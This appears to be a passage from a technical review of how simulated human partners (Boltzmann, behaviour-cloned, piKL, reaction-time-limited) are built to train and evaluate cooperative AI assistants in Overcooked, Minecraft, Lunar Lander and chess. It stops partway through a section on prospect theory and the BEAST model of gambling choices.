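A model that predicts people well might also make a good training partner for an assistant. Laidlaw and Dragan trained one set of agents with Boltzmann partners and another with habitual partners drawn from the policy distribution, then tested both with a human proxy. The Boltzmann-trained agents tended to score poorly. The agents trained with habitual partners did better in all three kitchens. Their scores approached those of agents trained with a behaviour-cloned partner but did not always match them, for example in Forced Coordination.

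This helps address the doubt that Carroll and colleagues left open. Like a human-like partner, a Boltzmann partner acts at random and leads an agent into unfamiliar situations, yet training with one did not help much. Noise alone therefore seems a poor explanation for the benefit of human-like partners, at least at the one noise level Laidlaw and Dragan tried (β = 10).

Whether the agents benefited from learning their partner's habits is less clear. Agents that could remember their partner's earlier play and adapt to it scored about the same as agents without memory. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are hard to train. The agents may also have had little to adapt to when playing with the proxy. It is a network without memory that copies a whole group of players, so it lacks the personal habits that the policy distribution is supposed to capture. If half the players always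 pass on the left and half on the right, the proxy picks a side afresh each time.

No people took part in this test. Laidlaw and Dragan justify the proxy on the grounds that agents' scores with it correlated well with their scores with people in the earlier study. Carroll and colleagues found the same general pattern with both, but they suspect that the effects were weaker with people because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, players learned which direction a self-play agent always carried its soup and stayed out of its way, which a fixed network can't do.

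Researchers still use such proxies. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) compares choosing an agent's practice kitchens by its score with choosing them by how far that score falls short of the best possible. Choosing by score led to better cooperation with a human proxy in all five test kitchens.

### A habit without a reason

The policy distribution includes no model of human psychology. Each simulated player draws its errors at random once and then repeats them, which makes the errors systematic. This helps to predict how real people play, but it does not explain why they err.

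A walker who always takes A may be myopic, uninformed or biased, like the agent in the corridor that always goes left. The habit model makes the same prediction in each case, so it can't be used to predict whether a sign saying that B is open would change the walker's route.

The model does link different situations to some extent. Someone who has started round the obstacle on the right will probably keep going, since turning back would waste time. But the random policies behind the distribution are drawn separately for each situation, so in the exact mathematical version every such link comes from the reward. A player who overlooks distant pots in one corner of the kitchen gives the model no particular reason to expect the same oversight in another corner. (The trained network may generalise more than the exact version does, but nothing in its training favours human patterns of error.)

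The model also treats habits as permanent. Suppose the walker takes A for four days, discovers that B is shorter, and takes B from then on. With the numbers in the table, the model still predicts A after three days of B and switches to B only after the fourth. Carroll and colleagues observed that people learn during a game, so this limitation matters in Overcooked too.

Like ordinary Boltzmann choice, the policy distribution assumes that people are usually close to optimal. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that it may fail for someone who plays very badly. Their results suggest that people play Overcooked well enough for the model to be useful, but the weakest pairs had been removed from the recordings.

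The other major assumption is that the observer knows the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference too, but they left this to future work. A small calculation partly supports them. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the walker likes A best or B best. If the walker likes A best, the shares of the A and B habits swap, so 70% of such people habitually take A. With independent noise, each day the walker takes A multiplies the odds that they like A best by 2.9. The odds reach 74 to 1 after four days and about 47,000 to 1 after ten. In the habit model they never rise above 3.5 to 1, because a person with a habit of taking A takes it every day, whatever they prefer.

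If the walker really likes B best, the habit model is still wrong, but it assigns a much lower probability to its wrong answer. As with the tempted café customer, more observations of the same behaviour won't correct the mistake.

### A partner with hand-built weaknesses

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, tried to build more of the reasons for people's behavior into the simulated partner. Their partner picks from a list of kitchen tasks, such as delivering a soup, and then works out how to walk there. Its choice of task depends on settings for how many tasks it looks ahead, whether it considers what the other cook is doing, and how readily it abandons a plan. Other settings control its movements. It makes Boltzmann choices between paths, can take epsilon-random actions, pauses at random, and may stop to "think" after finishing a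 task. When Knott and colleagues fitted the settings to recordings of people in four new kitchens, the chance of a pause at each step averaged 0.6.

They trained agents with this partner, then gave the agents short tests that each had an obvious right answer. In one, the agent is blocking the other cook, who is carrying a soup, so the agent should move aside. The hand-built partner itself passed 81% of the tests about unusual situations in the kitchen, compared with 21% for a behaviour-cloned player.

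The hand-built model was less useful as a training partner. Agents trained with hand-built partners generally did worse than agents trained with behaviour-cloned ones. Agents trained with one hand-built partner did cope better with unusual situations than agents trained with one behaviour-cloned partner, but this advantage disappeared when Knott and colleagues started the training games from positions in recorded human play, a simpler way to expose agents to the same variety. Training with many different hand-built partners usually made no difference or made performance worse, and Knott and colleagues suspect that so much variety made the task too hard to learn.

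Agents trained with a mixture of ten hand-built and ten behaviour-cloned partners had the highest average score, but their lead came entirely from one of the four kitchens. The test partners were also half hand-built and half behaviour-cloned, which favoured these agents. Knott and colleagues had tried testing agents with real people, but the players differed so much that a clear result would have required a huge number of them.

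## Assistants trained with simulated partners

Knott and colleagues did not get a clear answer from real people about which simulated partner produces the best assistant. Two later projects took opposite approaches. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) took their partner's mistakes from recordings of people playing. Simmons and colleagues trained without such recordings and gave their partners reaction times and perceptual limits from the scientific literature.

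### Building a house from a hidden plan

Laidlaw and colleagues used Minecraft, a block-building video game. The person sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to infer the design from the person's actions. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses a point for each incorrect one. Earlier studies of this kind involved fewer than 20 possible goals, but this game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

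The assistant contains a network that predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible moves and pick a promising one. Training takes about 8 million steps of play, so a simulated builder has to stand in for the person.

The researchers made eight simulated builders. Two learned from reward alone. The first trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, plus a bonus for varied actions that makes it approximate Boltzmann choice. The second trained with AlphaZero, which searches through possible moves. Three more copied people by behaviour cloning, using data from 18 games in which five people built houses. People built alone in half the games and with an experienced player's help in the other half. One network learned from each half and one from all 18 games. The last three builders used a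 method called piKL to combine these networks with planning.

The table compares four of the builders with people. The cloned and piKL builders are the versions based on all 18 games. The loss measures how well each builder predicts people building alone (lower is better).

| Builder | Loss | House finished after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (near-Boltzmann) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% |
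| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
| People | – | 42% | 80% |

The near-Boltzmann builder's loss of 12.23 means it gave people's actual actions a probability of about 1 in 200,000. A uniform guess among the game's roughly 20,000 actions would have scored about 10, so the builder predicted people worse than chance. The cloned builder predicted people best but worked much too slowly, probably because its small errors led it into situations that the recordings did not cover.

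### How piKL works

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL to make game-playing programs both strong and human-like. The version in Minecraft has four steps:

1. A network learns to copy recorded human actions.
2. Before each move, the planner simulates possible sequences of moves and estimates the value of each action.
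3. During this search, the planner favours actions that look valuable and actions to which the copying network gives a high probability. The network's influence on an action fades as the planner explores that action more often.
4. The planner chooses among the actions according to how often it explored each of them.

The result is a compromise between earning reward and staying close to human behaviour. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, write a closely related rule as

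P(a) ∝ h(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where h(a) is the copying network's probability for action a, and λ sets how closely the planner keeps to the human data. If the network gave every action the same probability, this would be ordinary Boltzmann choice with β = 1/λ.

The example of the three roads home shows what the human data add. Suppose people usually take the slightly slower road, worth 0.8 rather than 1.0, and end up in the canal, worth 0, on one trip in ten.

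| Road | Value | People | Boltzmann, β = 5 | piKL, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1.0 | 20% | 73% | 44% |
| Slightly slower | 0.8 | 70% | 27% | 56% |
| Canal | 0 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.15% |

Unlike any Boltzmann driver, the piKL driver prefers the slower road, because people do and the delay is small. But it almost never ends up in the canal, although people often do. Planning removes serious mistakes even when people really make them, so an assistant trained with this driver would learn that people prefer the slower road but have little chance to learn that they end up in the canal.

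Laidlaw and colleagues had to choose for themselves how much their Minecraft builder should plan. With the most planning they tried, it finished 60% of the house in five minutes, compared with 36% with the least. But the extra planning also made it slightly worse at predicting people, raising its loss from 1.91 to 2.28. They chose a value in between because the builder then worked at close to human speed. In professional Go games, by contrast, Jacob, Wu and colleagues had found that some planning improved the prediction of human moves, from 57.8% to 58.5%.

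### Which builder trained the best assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight builders, then tested every assistant with every builder. They measured how much of the house each pair completed and how many blocks the builder had to place or break. Assistants trained with piKL builders did best overall on both measures, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero builders did worst. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to model people as rational or Boltzmann-rational.

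The researchers chose the assistant trained with the combined piKL builder for further tests. With the assistant's help, that builder placed or broke 179 blocks per house, compared with 245 without it, and the assistant built about 26% of the house.

The comparison between builders was not quite even. Six of the eight test builders were based on the same 18 recordings, so an assistant trained with a piKL builder was mostly tested with builders closely related to its training partner. The builders also differed in skill, not only in the kind of mistake they made. The PPO builder almost finishes the house in five minutes, which leaves an assistant little time to help. A noisier Boltzmann builder that worked at human speed might have been a better training partner, but none of the eight fit that description.

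Sixteen people then tried the chosen assistant. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four more times, once alone, once with the assistant, once with another assistant that had learned to copy a human helper, and once with a human expert. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the piKL-trained assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the expert. It behaved like a thoughtful helper in several ways, such as often removing the remaining misplaced blocks after a participant broke one or two.

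The trial did not include assistants trained with a PPO, AlphaZero or cloned builder. It is good evidence that training with a piKL builder can produce a useful assistant, but it does not show whether assistants trained with the other builders would have done worse with real people.

Hu and colleagues compared two agents, trained with different partners, by having them play Hanabi with people. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. One agent trained with a network that had learned to imitate about 235,000 human games. The other trained with piKL partners of varied skill, made from the same network by changing λ. With 56 players of mixed ability, the first agent averaged 16.7 points out of 25 and the second 17.2, a difference well within the margin of error. In repeated games with experts, they averaged 21.2 and 22.2, and the difference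 was again not statistically significant (p = 0.097). The second agent also had other advantages, such as searching ahead during play, so even a clear win would not have shown that its training partners were the reason.

### Partners with human reaction times

Simmons and colleagues divided the controls of Lunar Lander between an assistant and a simulated partner. The assistant fires the main engine and the partner fires the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone.

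The simulated partner takes an average of 80 to 110 milliseconds to process what it sees and another 60 to 80 to press a key, or 140 to 190 in total. After each press, it has a recovery period that averages 120 to 150 milliseconds. The delays vary from press to press, with an occasional long lapse.

The partner also misses small changes in speed and tilt. According to Weber's law, the smallest change people can notice in a quantity is a roughly constant fraction of its original value. With a 10% threshold, a partner that last registered a speed of 2 notices no change until the speed reaches 2.2 or drops to 1.8. Simmons and colleagues took their thresholds from experiments on human vision, with adjustments for low speeds and nearly upright craft.

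Each partner gets its own typical delays and its own sensitivity, then learns to land as well as it can within those limits. As with the limited-sight agents of Rabinowitz and colleagues, the designers specify the limits, and the mistakes follow from them. Simmons and colleagues considered rewarding some partners for taking risks or saving fuel, but thought this would reflect the designers' assumptions more than real differences between people.

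The study compared four ways of training assistants. The first used a pool of 45 constrained partners. The second used 45 partners taken from three stages of 15 training runs, so their skill varied. The third used a population of 46 agents, each of which trained with the other 45. In the fourth, an assistant and a single partner learned together from scratch. None of the partners erred through Boltzmann choice or epsilon-random action, so the study compares human limits with other sources of variety but not with noise.

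### Do the constrained partners play like people?

In a pilot study, 20 people new to the game, 45 constrained agents and 45 unconstrained agents each flew ten solo landings. Simmons and colleagues compared the groups on 22 features, such as how long they held each key and how fast they descended, using a distance that is zero when two groups behave identically. The constrained agents were closer to the people (4.12) than the unconstrained agents were (7.41), but they were still easy to tell from people, since two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart.

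The constrained agents matched people best in how long they held the side thrusters: about 300 milliseconds for people, 280 for constrained agents and 47 for unconstrained ones. But people took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, while the constrained agents took only 131. This may be partly because the perceptual filter does not cover rotation speed, a gap that Simmons and colleagues acknowledge. An agent could use that speed to work out a tilt it was not supposed to notice.

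People also tended to favour one side thruster over the other, but the constrained agents showed less of this preference than the unconstrained ones. Slower reactions did not produce this preference, which is a personal habit of the kind that Laidlaw and Dragan tried to capture in Overcooked.

### Results with unfamiliar partners

Simmons and colleagues trained ten assistants under each condition and tested them with partners of all four kinds. Nearly all the individual partners were new to the assistants. The table shows the average score.

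| Assistant's training partners | Same kind of partner | Other three kinds | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 203 | 267 | 251 |
| Population of 46 agents | 278 | 243 | 252 |
| Different stages of training | 280 | 233 | 244 |
| One partner learning alongside | 243 | 223 | 228 |

Only the assistants trained with constrained partners did better with other kinds of partner than with their own. This result is less impressive because every assistant scored lowest with constrained partners, so any other kind was easier. When Simmons and colleagues compared assistants on kinds of partner that neither had trained with, those trained with constrained partners did about as well as those trained with either of the other two pools.

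The scores with constrained partners are more informative because these partners were designed to resemble people. Assistants trained with such partners averaged 203, and those from the population of 46 averaged 193, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Assistants trained with constrained partners also scored 21 points higher than those trained with partners from different stages of training, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. Training an assistant specifically for human-like delays therefore brought at most a modest benefit.

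When the paper appeared, Simmons and colleagues had not yet run their study with human teammates. They planned to have 100 people play alone and with each of the four kinds of assistant, partly to find out whether scores with simulated partners predict scores with people.

### Copying mistakes or deriving them

Recordings of human play can supply mistakes that no designer has thought of. If most people forget the back wall of a house, a cloned builder will probably forget it too. But like the human proxy in Overcooked, a network that copies a whole group tends to lose the mistakes particular to each person. Jacob, Wu and colleagues point out that chess models trained on weak players seem to play better than those players, because the models average out individual errors. Laidlaw and colleagues gave their cloned builders a memory, which in principle lets a builder stay skilled or unskilled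 throughout a game.

Recordings also help little in situations they do not cover, and a new assistant can easily create such situations. Hu and colleagues warn that an assistant may learn strategies that exploit a cloned partner's arbitrary reactions and then confuse real people. Adding a planner helps the partner act sensibly in unfamiliar situations, but it also stops the partner from making serious mistakes, as in the canal example. Another fault of the piKL builder is that it plans as though the assistant will do nothing.

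Giving a simulated partner measured human limits requires no recordings of the task, and the limits produce mistakes in any situation that demands speed or precision. In Lunar Lander, they make the partner respond late and miss the start of a tilt. They would matter much less in a slow task such as choosing where to put a wall.

The constraints also don't make a partner ignorant or biased in its beliefs. The constrained partners trained for up to 2.5 million steps, or about 14 hours of continuous play, which was long enough to learn how the craft moves. The people in the Lunar Lander recordings that Hong and colleagues used often misjudged gravity. A partner that has learned the correct gravity will not make that mistake, even if its reactions are slow.

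### Coping with a partner without understanding it

An assistant can work well with an erratic partner without learning why the partner errs. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game between two artificial players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons. An odd-numbered bulb lights up for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, and Bob has to name the animal.

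Pairs that trained together succeeded, but Bob often failed with a new Alice because her favourite buttons lit bulbs he had never seen. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with every partner. Random behaviour was ideal training for this game because Bob needs to see all the bulbs and gains nothing from knowing Alice's habits.

Results from Overcooked also suggest that an assistant trained with varied partners may do better simply because it has seen more positions in the game. Gessler and colleagues trained agents only with copies of themselves, which gave them no opportunity to learn how partners differ. But many practice games started from positions that had come up when different agents played together. In one kitchen, Counter Circuit, this raised the average score with unfamiliar agents from 59 to 140. In Forced Coordination, it raised the score from 138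 to 193, close to the 200 that agents scored with their own copies. All the test partners were artificial.

Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens in which one cook may know the recipe and the other has to infer it from what the first cook does. Experience with a wider range of positions was not enough in these kitchens.

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) examined what an agent's memory holds about its partner. The agent's partners in the game Overcooked differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could decide which job its partner did. After training, the researchers could estimate a partner's speed at each job from the numbers in the agent's memory. Their estimates were much less accurate when the agent had no control over its partner's job, even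 though it had trained with the same variety of partners. Such an agent retained less about its partner's speed than an agent that had trained with only one partner.

In another experiment, the partners differed in how often they acted at random, from about 5% of the time to 95%. The agents could not see their partners, but those trained with a range of partners still served an average of 9.4 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for those trained with a single partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues interpret this as another case of partner modelling, though greater robustness could also explain the higher score. Either way, because the partners' mistakes were random, an agent could learn at most how often they happened.

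In the split-control Lunar Lander, a partner may let the craft drift because it reacts late or misjudges gravity. The assistant controls only the main engine, and the same burst of thrust may help in both cases. An assistant that could also give advice would have more reason to learn the difference, because a warning about gravity would help only the partner that misjudges it.

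## Limited planning depth and human mistakes in chess and other planning tasks

Simmons and colleagues compared their slow-reacting partners with people before training assistants for those partners. The studies of reward inference that used short-horizon agents to represent myopia did not compare those agents with people. Chess is well suited to this comparison because chess websites have long offered opponents with limited planning depth and hold records of many millions of human games.

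### Weakened engines and human players

A chess engine is a program that chooses a move by examining possible continuations and scoring the positions they lead to. Its depth is the number of moves it looks ahead, counting both sides' moves. The website Lichess lets people play against eight versions of an engine, each with a different depth limit. The limits make the engine weak enough for most people to have a chance of winning. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, asked whether engines weakened this way also make the moves that weaker human players make.

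Lichess gives every player a rating, and the average is about 1525. Nine test sets covered ratings from 1100 to 1900, each with about 500,000 positions from games between players of similar strength. The sets left out each player's first five moves, which people often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. A program scored a hit when it chose the same move as the person.

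They tested three families of program. Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, searched to depths between 1 and 15. Leela is a neural network that learns chess by playing against itself, and its weaker versions are copies saved earlier in training. Maia uses much the same network design as Leela but learned from human games by behaviour cloning. Each of its nine networks was trained on 12 million games from a different rating band. Maia plays the move its network gives the highest probability, without searching ahead.

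| Program | Best accuracy | Rating of the players it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, weak version | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, medium version | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2% | 1700 |
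| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |

Every version of Stockfish, including the shallow ones, predicted strong players better than weak ones, which suggests that a depth limit does not make an engine play like a beginner. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest version was the best predictor. Most versions of Leela were about equally accurate at all ratings. One of them matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

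Each Maia network was most accurate for players near the rating it had trained on. The worst pairing was the network trained on 1900-rated players predicting the moves of 1100-rated players. It still matched 46% of moves, equal to the best result of any engine.

### Right strength, wrong mistakes

A depth limit can give an engine the same results as a human player while making it worse at predicting that player's moves. Suppose a weak player finds the best move in half of all positions. An engine that always finds the best move matches this player 50% of the time. Suppose a depth limit then weakens the engine until it also finds the best move in only half of all positions. If the engine and the player err independently, both find the best move 25% of the time and both err 25% of the time. If they pick the same wrong move in a tenth of the positions where both err, they match 27.5% of the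 time overall. The weakened engine predicts the player better than the perfect engine only if it makes the same mistakes in the same positions.

Limiting a chess engine's search depth does little to make it play like a weak human. The Maia network trained on 1100-rated players, which approximates typical weak play fairly well, chose the same move as Stockfish in 42% of positions when Stockfish searched to depth 15, 38% at depth 5 and 43% at depth 1. The Maia networks for the weakest and strongest players agreed with each other 65% of the time, more than any Maia network agreed with any engine.

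McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's results imply a score for an engine with random errors, although they did not test one. Random error never makes a worse move more likely than a better one, so a noisy Stockfish's most likely move is always the one Stockfish rates highest. A noise model built on the depth-15 version would therefore match at most 41% of human moves, whatever the amount of noise, and no other depth limit they tested did better.

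The best Maia network is 12 points ahead of that figure, so people must tend to prefer some other move in many positions. Not all of these moves are mistakes, since several moves may be about equally good and people may favour one of them. But Maia also predicted people's blunders better than Leela did. Maia outputs only one move per position, so a blunder it predicts correctly is the move it rated most likely for players of that strength. This is systematic error in a strict sense, and random noise around the best move can't reproduce it.

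The study does not establish why depth limits produce mistakes unlike those humans make, but the way Stockfish works suggests an answer. A depth-limited engine misses very little within its search depth, and even at depth 1 it keeps the full scoring rules that chess experts developed for it. A human beginner might follow one attack for six moves and fail to see that a bishop in the far corner can take the queen. No depth limit reproduces this uneven attention.

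### Predicting moves and blunders from human games

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained networks to predict whether a player was about to blunder, defined as making a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half the test positions led to blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their best network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings, the time left and an engine's evaluation of the position. For positions that many players had faced, a network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of those players had blundered.

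These results are weaker evidence of systematic error than they seem. Suppose a player moves at random 10% of the time and otherwise plays well. In a position with 30 legal moves, this player blunders 9.7% of the time if only one move is safe, but 1.7% of the time if 25 are. A network trained only on such players could learn to recognise dangerous positions without learning anything about how people think.

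Later networks predict human moves more accurately. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several networks on 884,049 positions from fast games on Lichess. The original Maia matched 51.6% of moves and its successor, Maia-2, matched 52.0%. Allie, a 2025 network that treats a game as a sequence of moves, as a language model treats text, reached 55.7%. The new network, Maia-3, reached 57.1% with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. That was the best result on this test when the paper appeared in May 2026.

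Nobody knows how much higher the figure could go. Two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, so no program can match every player's move.

Planning contributed very little to this progress. Allie gained 0.2 points from adding search, and Maia-3 does not use search. In the original Maia study, a small search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. A network trained on enough human games can apparently predict the results of people's planning without doing any planning itself.

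Earlier moves, on the other hand, help a good deal. The original Maia gained about 3 points from seeing the last six moves by each player, and Monroe and colleagues found a substantial gain from seeing the previous seven positions. The best move in chess depends almost entirely on the current position, so a Boltzmann player's past moves would add almost nothing once its skill is known. But human players follow plans, and their recent moves show which plan they are following. Monroe and colleagues also cite work showing that a program can identify individual players from a few of their games, and that further training on one person's games improves predictions for that person. A player's recurring habits may include good moves as well as bad ones.

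Two smaller projects from 2025 also predict moves without a model of planning. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses n-gram models, which predict the next move from how often it followed the same short sequence of moves in earlier games. Using a separate model for each skill group improved accuracy by up to 39.1% over the project's own benchmark. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, 2025) reports a 25% improvement for intermediate players from giving a learning program features chosen by chess experts. That work concentrates on openings, which the Maia tests largely leave out, so its figure can't be compared with the 57.1%.

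### What a human-like planner needs besides depth

A network that copies human moves does not explain them. It might predict that a player will lose a knight without indicating whether the player looked too few moves ahead or failed to notice the attacking piece, which a coach would want to know.

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, built a model that separates these causes. They used a simpler game than chess, in which two players take turns to place pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares and try to get four in a row. Their model chooses a move as follows:

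1. It looks for certain patterns of pieces on the board, but randomly leaves some of them out, as a person might overlook them.
2. It scores a position by adding up the patterns for each side. Some patterns count for more than others, and a little random noise makes the score imprecise.
3. It extends the most promising sequence of moves by one move, scores the results, and repeats.
4. It drops moves whose scores are much too low, a shortcut called pruning. Pruning saves effort but can discard a winning sequence that starts badly.
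5. It stops at a random point and plays the move that looks best.

The researchers fitted the model to each of 40 people, who played against each other without time limits. It predicted 40.8% of their moves in positions not used for fitting. They then compared it with 22 alternatives, some of which lacked one of its parts. The pattern-based scores, the search, and the overlooked patterns turned out to be essential for predicting human choices. Van Opheusden and colleagues do not list pruning, which is also part of the model, as essential.

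The fitted depth was four to six moves, counting both players' moves, which is more than participants reported or earlier studies had found. The figure is probably too high, because the model often keeps searching after its decision is clear. A version with a more sensible stopping rule gave lower depths. The noise also builds up along a sequence, so the later moves of a six-move plan are vague.

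In another experiment, 30 people practised over five sessions and improved by about 90 rating points. According to the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of these points and fewer oversights for 46. A simulated beginner with a depth limit but perfect attention would therefore lack a weakness that mattered at least as much as shallow planning. When the time limit was 20 seconds per move instead of 5, people planned further ahead but also overlooked more, and they played no better.

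This model draws new random oversights for each move, but these produce different mistakes from random action. Suppose a player must block an opponent's threat, where blocking is worth 1 and the only alternative is worth 0. Boltzmann choice assumes the player knows these values and makes worse moves less likely, so a Boltzmann player with β = 5 fails to block less than 1% of the time. A player who overlooks each pattern 20% of the time may miss the threat far more often, because the chance of an oversight does not depend on how serious the resulting mistake would be.

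Depth also varies with the task and the player's experience, so one fixed limit may not fit even a single person. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* gave people phone puzzles in which they had to collect gems without visiting any point twice. In some puzzles a player could always go to the nearest gem, while others required a plan for up to eight gems. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* treats the four-in-a-row model, which searches to a depth of about five, as a model of expert play. It contrasts this with a simpler model of people new to a game, which searches less deeply.

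### Inferring how far someone plans

If planning depth differs between people and situations, an observer can try to infer it. Jacob and colleagues proposed a general method for this, the latent inference budget model. The budget is the amount of computation that an agent spends on a decision, such as the number of steps it looks ahead. The observer cannot see the budget, so the model averages over all the possibilities:

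P(action | situation) = Σ P(budget | agent) × P(action | situation, budget)

The method sets the budget probabilities for each agent, or group of agents, to the values that make the observed actions most likely. If the agent in the corridor goes for the 1 when the 10 is six steps away, but reliably turns towards the 10 when it is four steps away, it must look four or five steps ahead. The calculation takes little compute because a search to depth six passes through depths one to five, so the observer gets the predictions for every smaller budget from the same search.

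In the mazes with five agents of different depths, this method recovered the depths almost perfectly, whereas the fitted values of β had been uninformative. It also predicted the agents' moves much better than Boltzmann choice did. The table compares its accuracy on these agents with its accuracy on two sets of human data.

| Data | Rival method | Rival's accuracy | Inferred budget |
|---|---|---|---|
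| Simulated maze agents | Boltzmann choice | 20% | 44% |
| People describing colours, grouped by skill | Boltzmann choice | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| People describing colours, grouped by difficulty | Boltzmann choice | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| People playing chess, grouped by rating | Search with adjustable trust in a copying network | 43.77% | 44.17% |

Inferring the budget had a large advantage in the mazes but almost none with people. In the colour game, one person describes one of three colours and another has to pick it out. The budget is the number of steps of reasoning about how the other person will understand the words. Inferring it raised the score by a tenth of a percentage point when Jacob and colleagues grouped the players by skill, and lowered it by almost a point when they grouped the rounds by difficulty. There was little room for improvement, since a listener model that took every description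 literally already scored 83.3%.

The gain in chess was 0.4 points over a rival model that also searched ahead. The rival's adjustable setting controlled how far its search could depart from the moves suggested by a network trained on human games. The result therefore shows a small advantage for one way of fitting a search over another. Because the rival was not a noise model, the result doesn't show how well Boltzmann choice would have done.

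The maze agents were ideal for the method because they differed only in search depth, and the observer used the same search and scoring rule as they did. Human players also differ in what they notice and how they judge a position. An observer that can adjust only search depth has to account for those differences by changing the depth.

The copying network alone scored 42.06% on the chess data, and adding a search with a fixed budget raised this to 43.64%. That conflicts with the Maia study, in which search made predictions worse. One possible reason is that the search used by Jacob and colleagues stays close to the copying network when it makes its final choice, much as the piKL builder does in Minecraft. Their network was also smaller than Maia and trained on far fewer games, which may have left more room for search to improve its predictions.

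The inferred budgets are informative even where they barely improve the predictions. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. In the colour game, according to the method, the weakest players used words literally, while stronger ones sometimes considered how a listener would interpret them. The fitted Boltzmann values showed no such clear pattern. An assistant could use an estimate like this to decide how much to explain, although these experiments didn't test that.

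### How people interpret a failed plan

People infer that others plan badly. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, a simulated agent playing a game of doors, keys and gems works out only part of a plan, carries it out and then plans again. The amount of search varies at random. The search relies on a rough estimate of distance that ignores locked doors, so the agent may set off for a gem without the keys it needs. It may also take a step it did not intend.

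One recording shows the agent using a key on the first of two doors in front of a red gem, when it should have collected two more keys first. It then gets stuck at the second door. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, even though they could see that it would never get there. At that moment, the Boltzmann model assigned a lower probability to the red gem and a higher one to a yellow gem, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. A Boltzmann agent calculates the consequences of every action correctly before it adds noise, so it would have little reason to waste a key this way.

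*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* reports a correlation of 0.88 across all 16 recordings between the full model's estimates of the agent's goal and people's guesses, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The Boltzmann model's correlation was lower. In a second experiment, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell a word and sometimes misspelled it. The full model's correlation was 0.89 in this experiment, where it also allowed the agent to confuse one goal with another.

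Random noise was an adequate model of some mistakes. In the gem game, the models with only action noise had their slight advantage when the agent slipped, and in the block game the Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted plans. The agent could undo the mistakes in those plans in one or two actions, so they looked much like slips. The two explanations differ when a mistake lasts longer or cannot be undone.

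These correlations measure only how people interpret mistakes. The participants watched recordings and guessed the goal, and the researchers had designed the mistakes in advance. Nobody checked whether people who play the game lock themselves out as the agent did, or for the same reason. A player who wasted a key might have planned too few steps ahead, or planned far enough but overlooked the second door. An observer who shares most people's intuitions would identify the right gem in both cases, but advice to think further ahead would help only a player who had planned too few steps.

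## Synthetic gambling choices generated from a psychological theory

Psychologists have studied choices between gambles for decades and have developed formulas that describe many of the mistakes people repeatedly make. A designer can use these formulas to simulate people who make the same kinds of mistakes as participants in experiments, instead of adding noise or limiting planning depth. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) trained a network on the choices of simulated gamblers and then tested it on choices made by people.

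### A theory of how people choose between gambles

Most people turn down a coin toss that would win or lose them $100. The toss has an expected value of zero, the same as doing nothing, so a chooser who cared only about expected value would be indifferent. (The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.) Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, replaces expected value with

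V = Σ π(p) × v(x)

Here π distorts each probability p, and v gives the subjective value of each payoff x, which can depend on whether x is a gain or a loss.

Bourgin and colleagues used a more recent theory called BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. A BEAST agent chooses gamble A over gamble B if

[BEV(A) − BEV(B)] + [ST(A) − ST(B)] + e > 0

BEV is the agent's best estimate of a gamble's expected value, ST is the average of a few outcomes that the agent imagines, and e is random error. The imagined outcomes introduce four biases:

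- expecting the worst outcome
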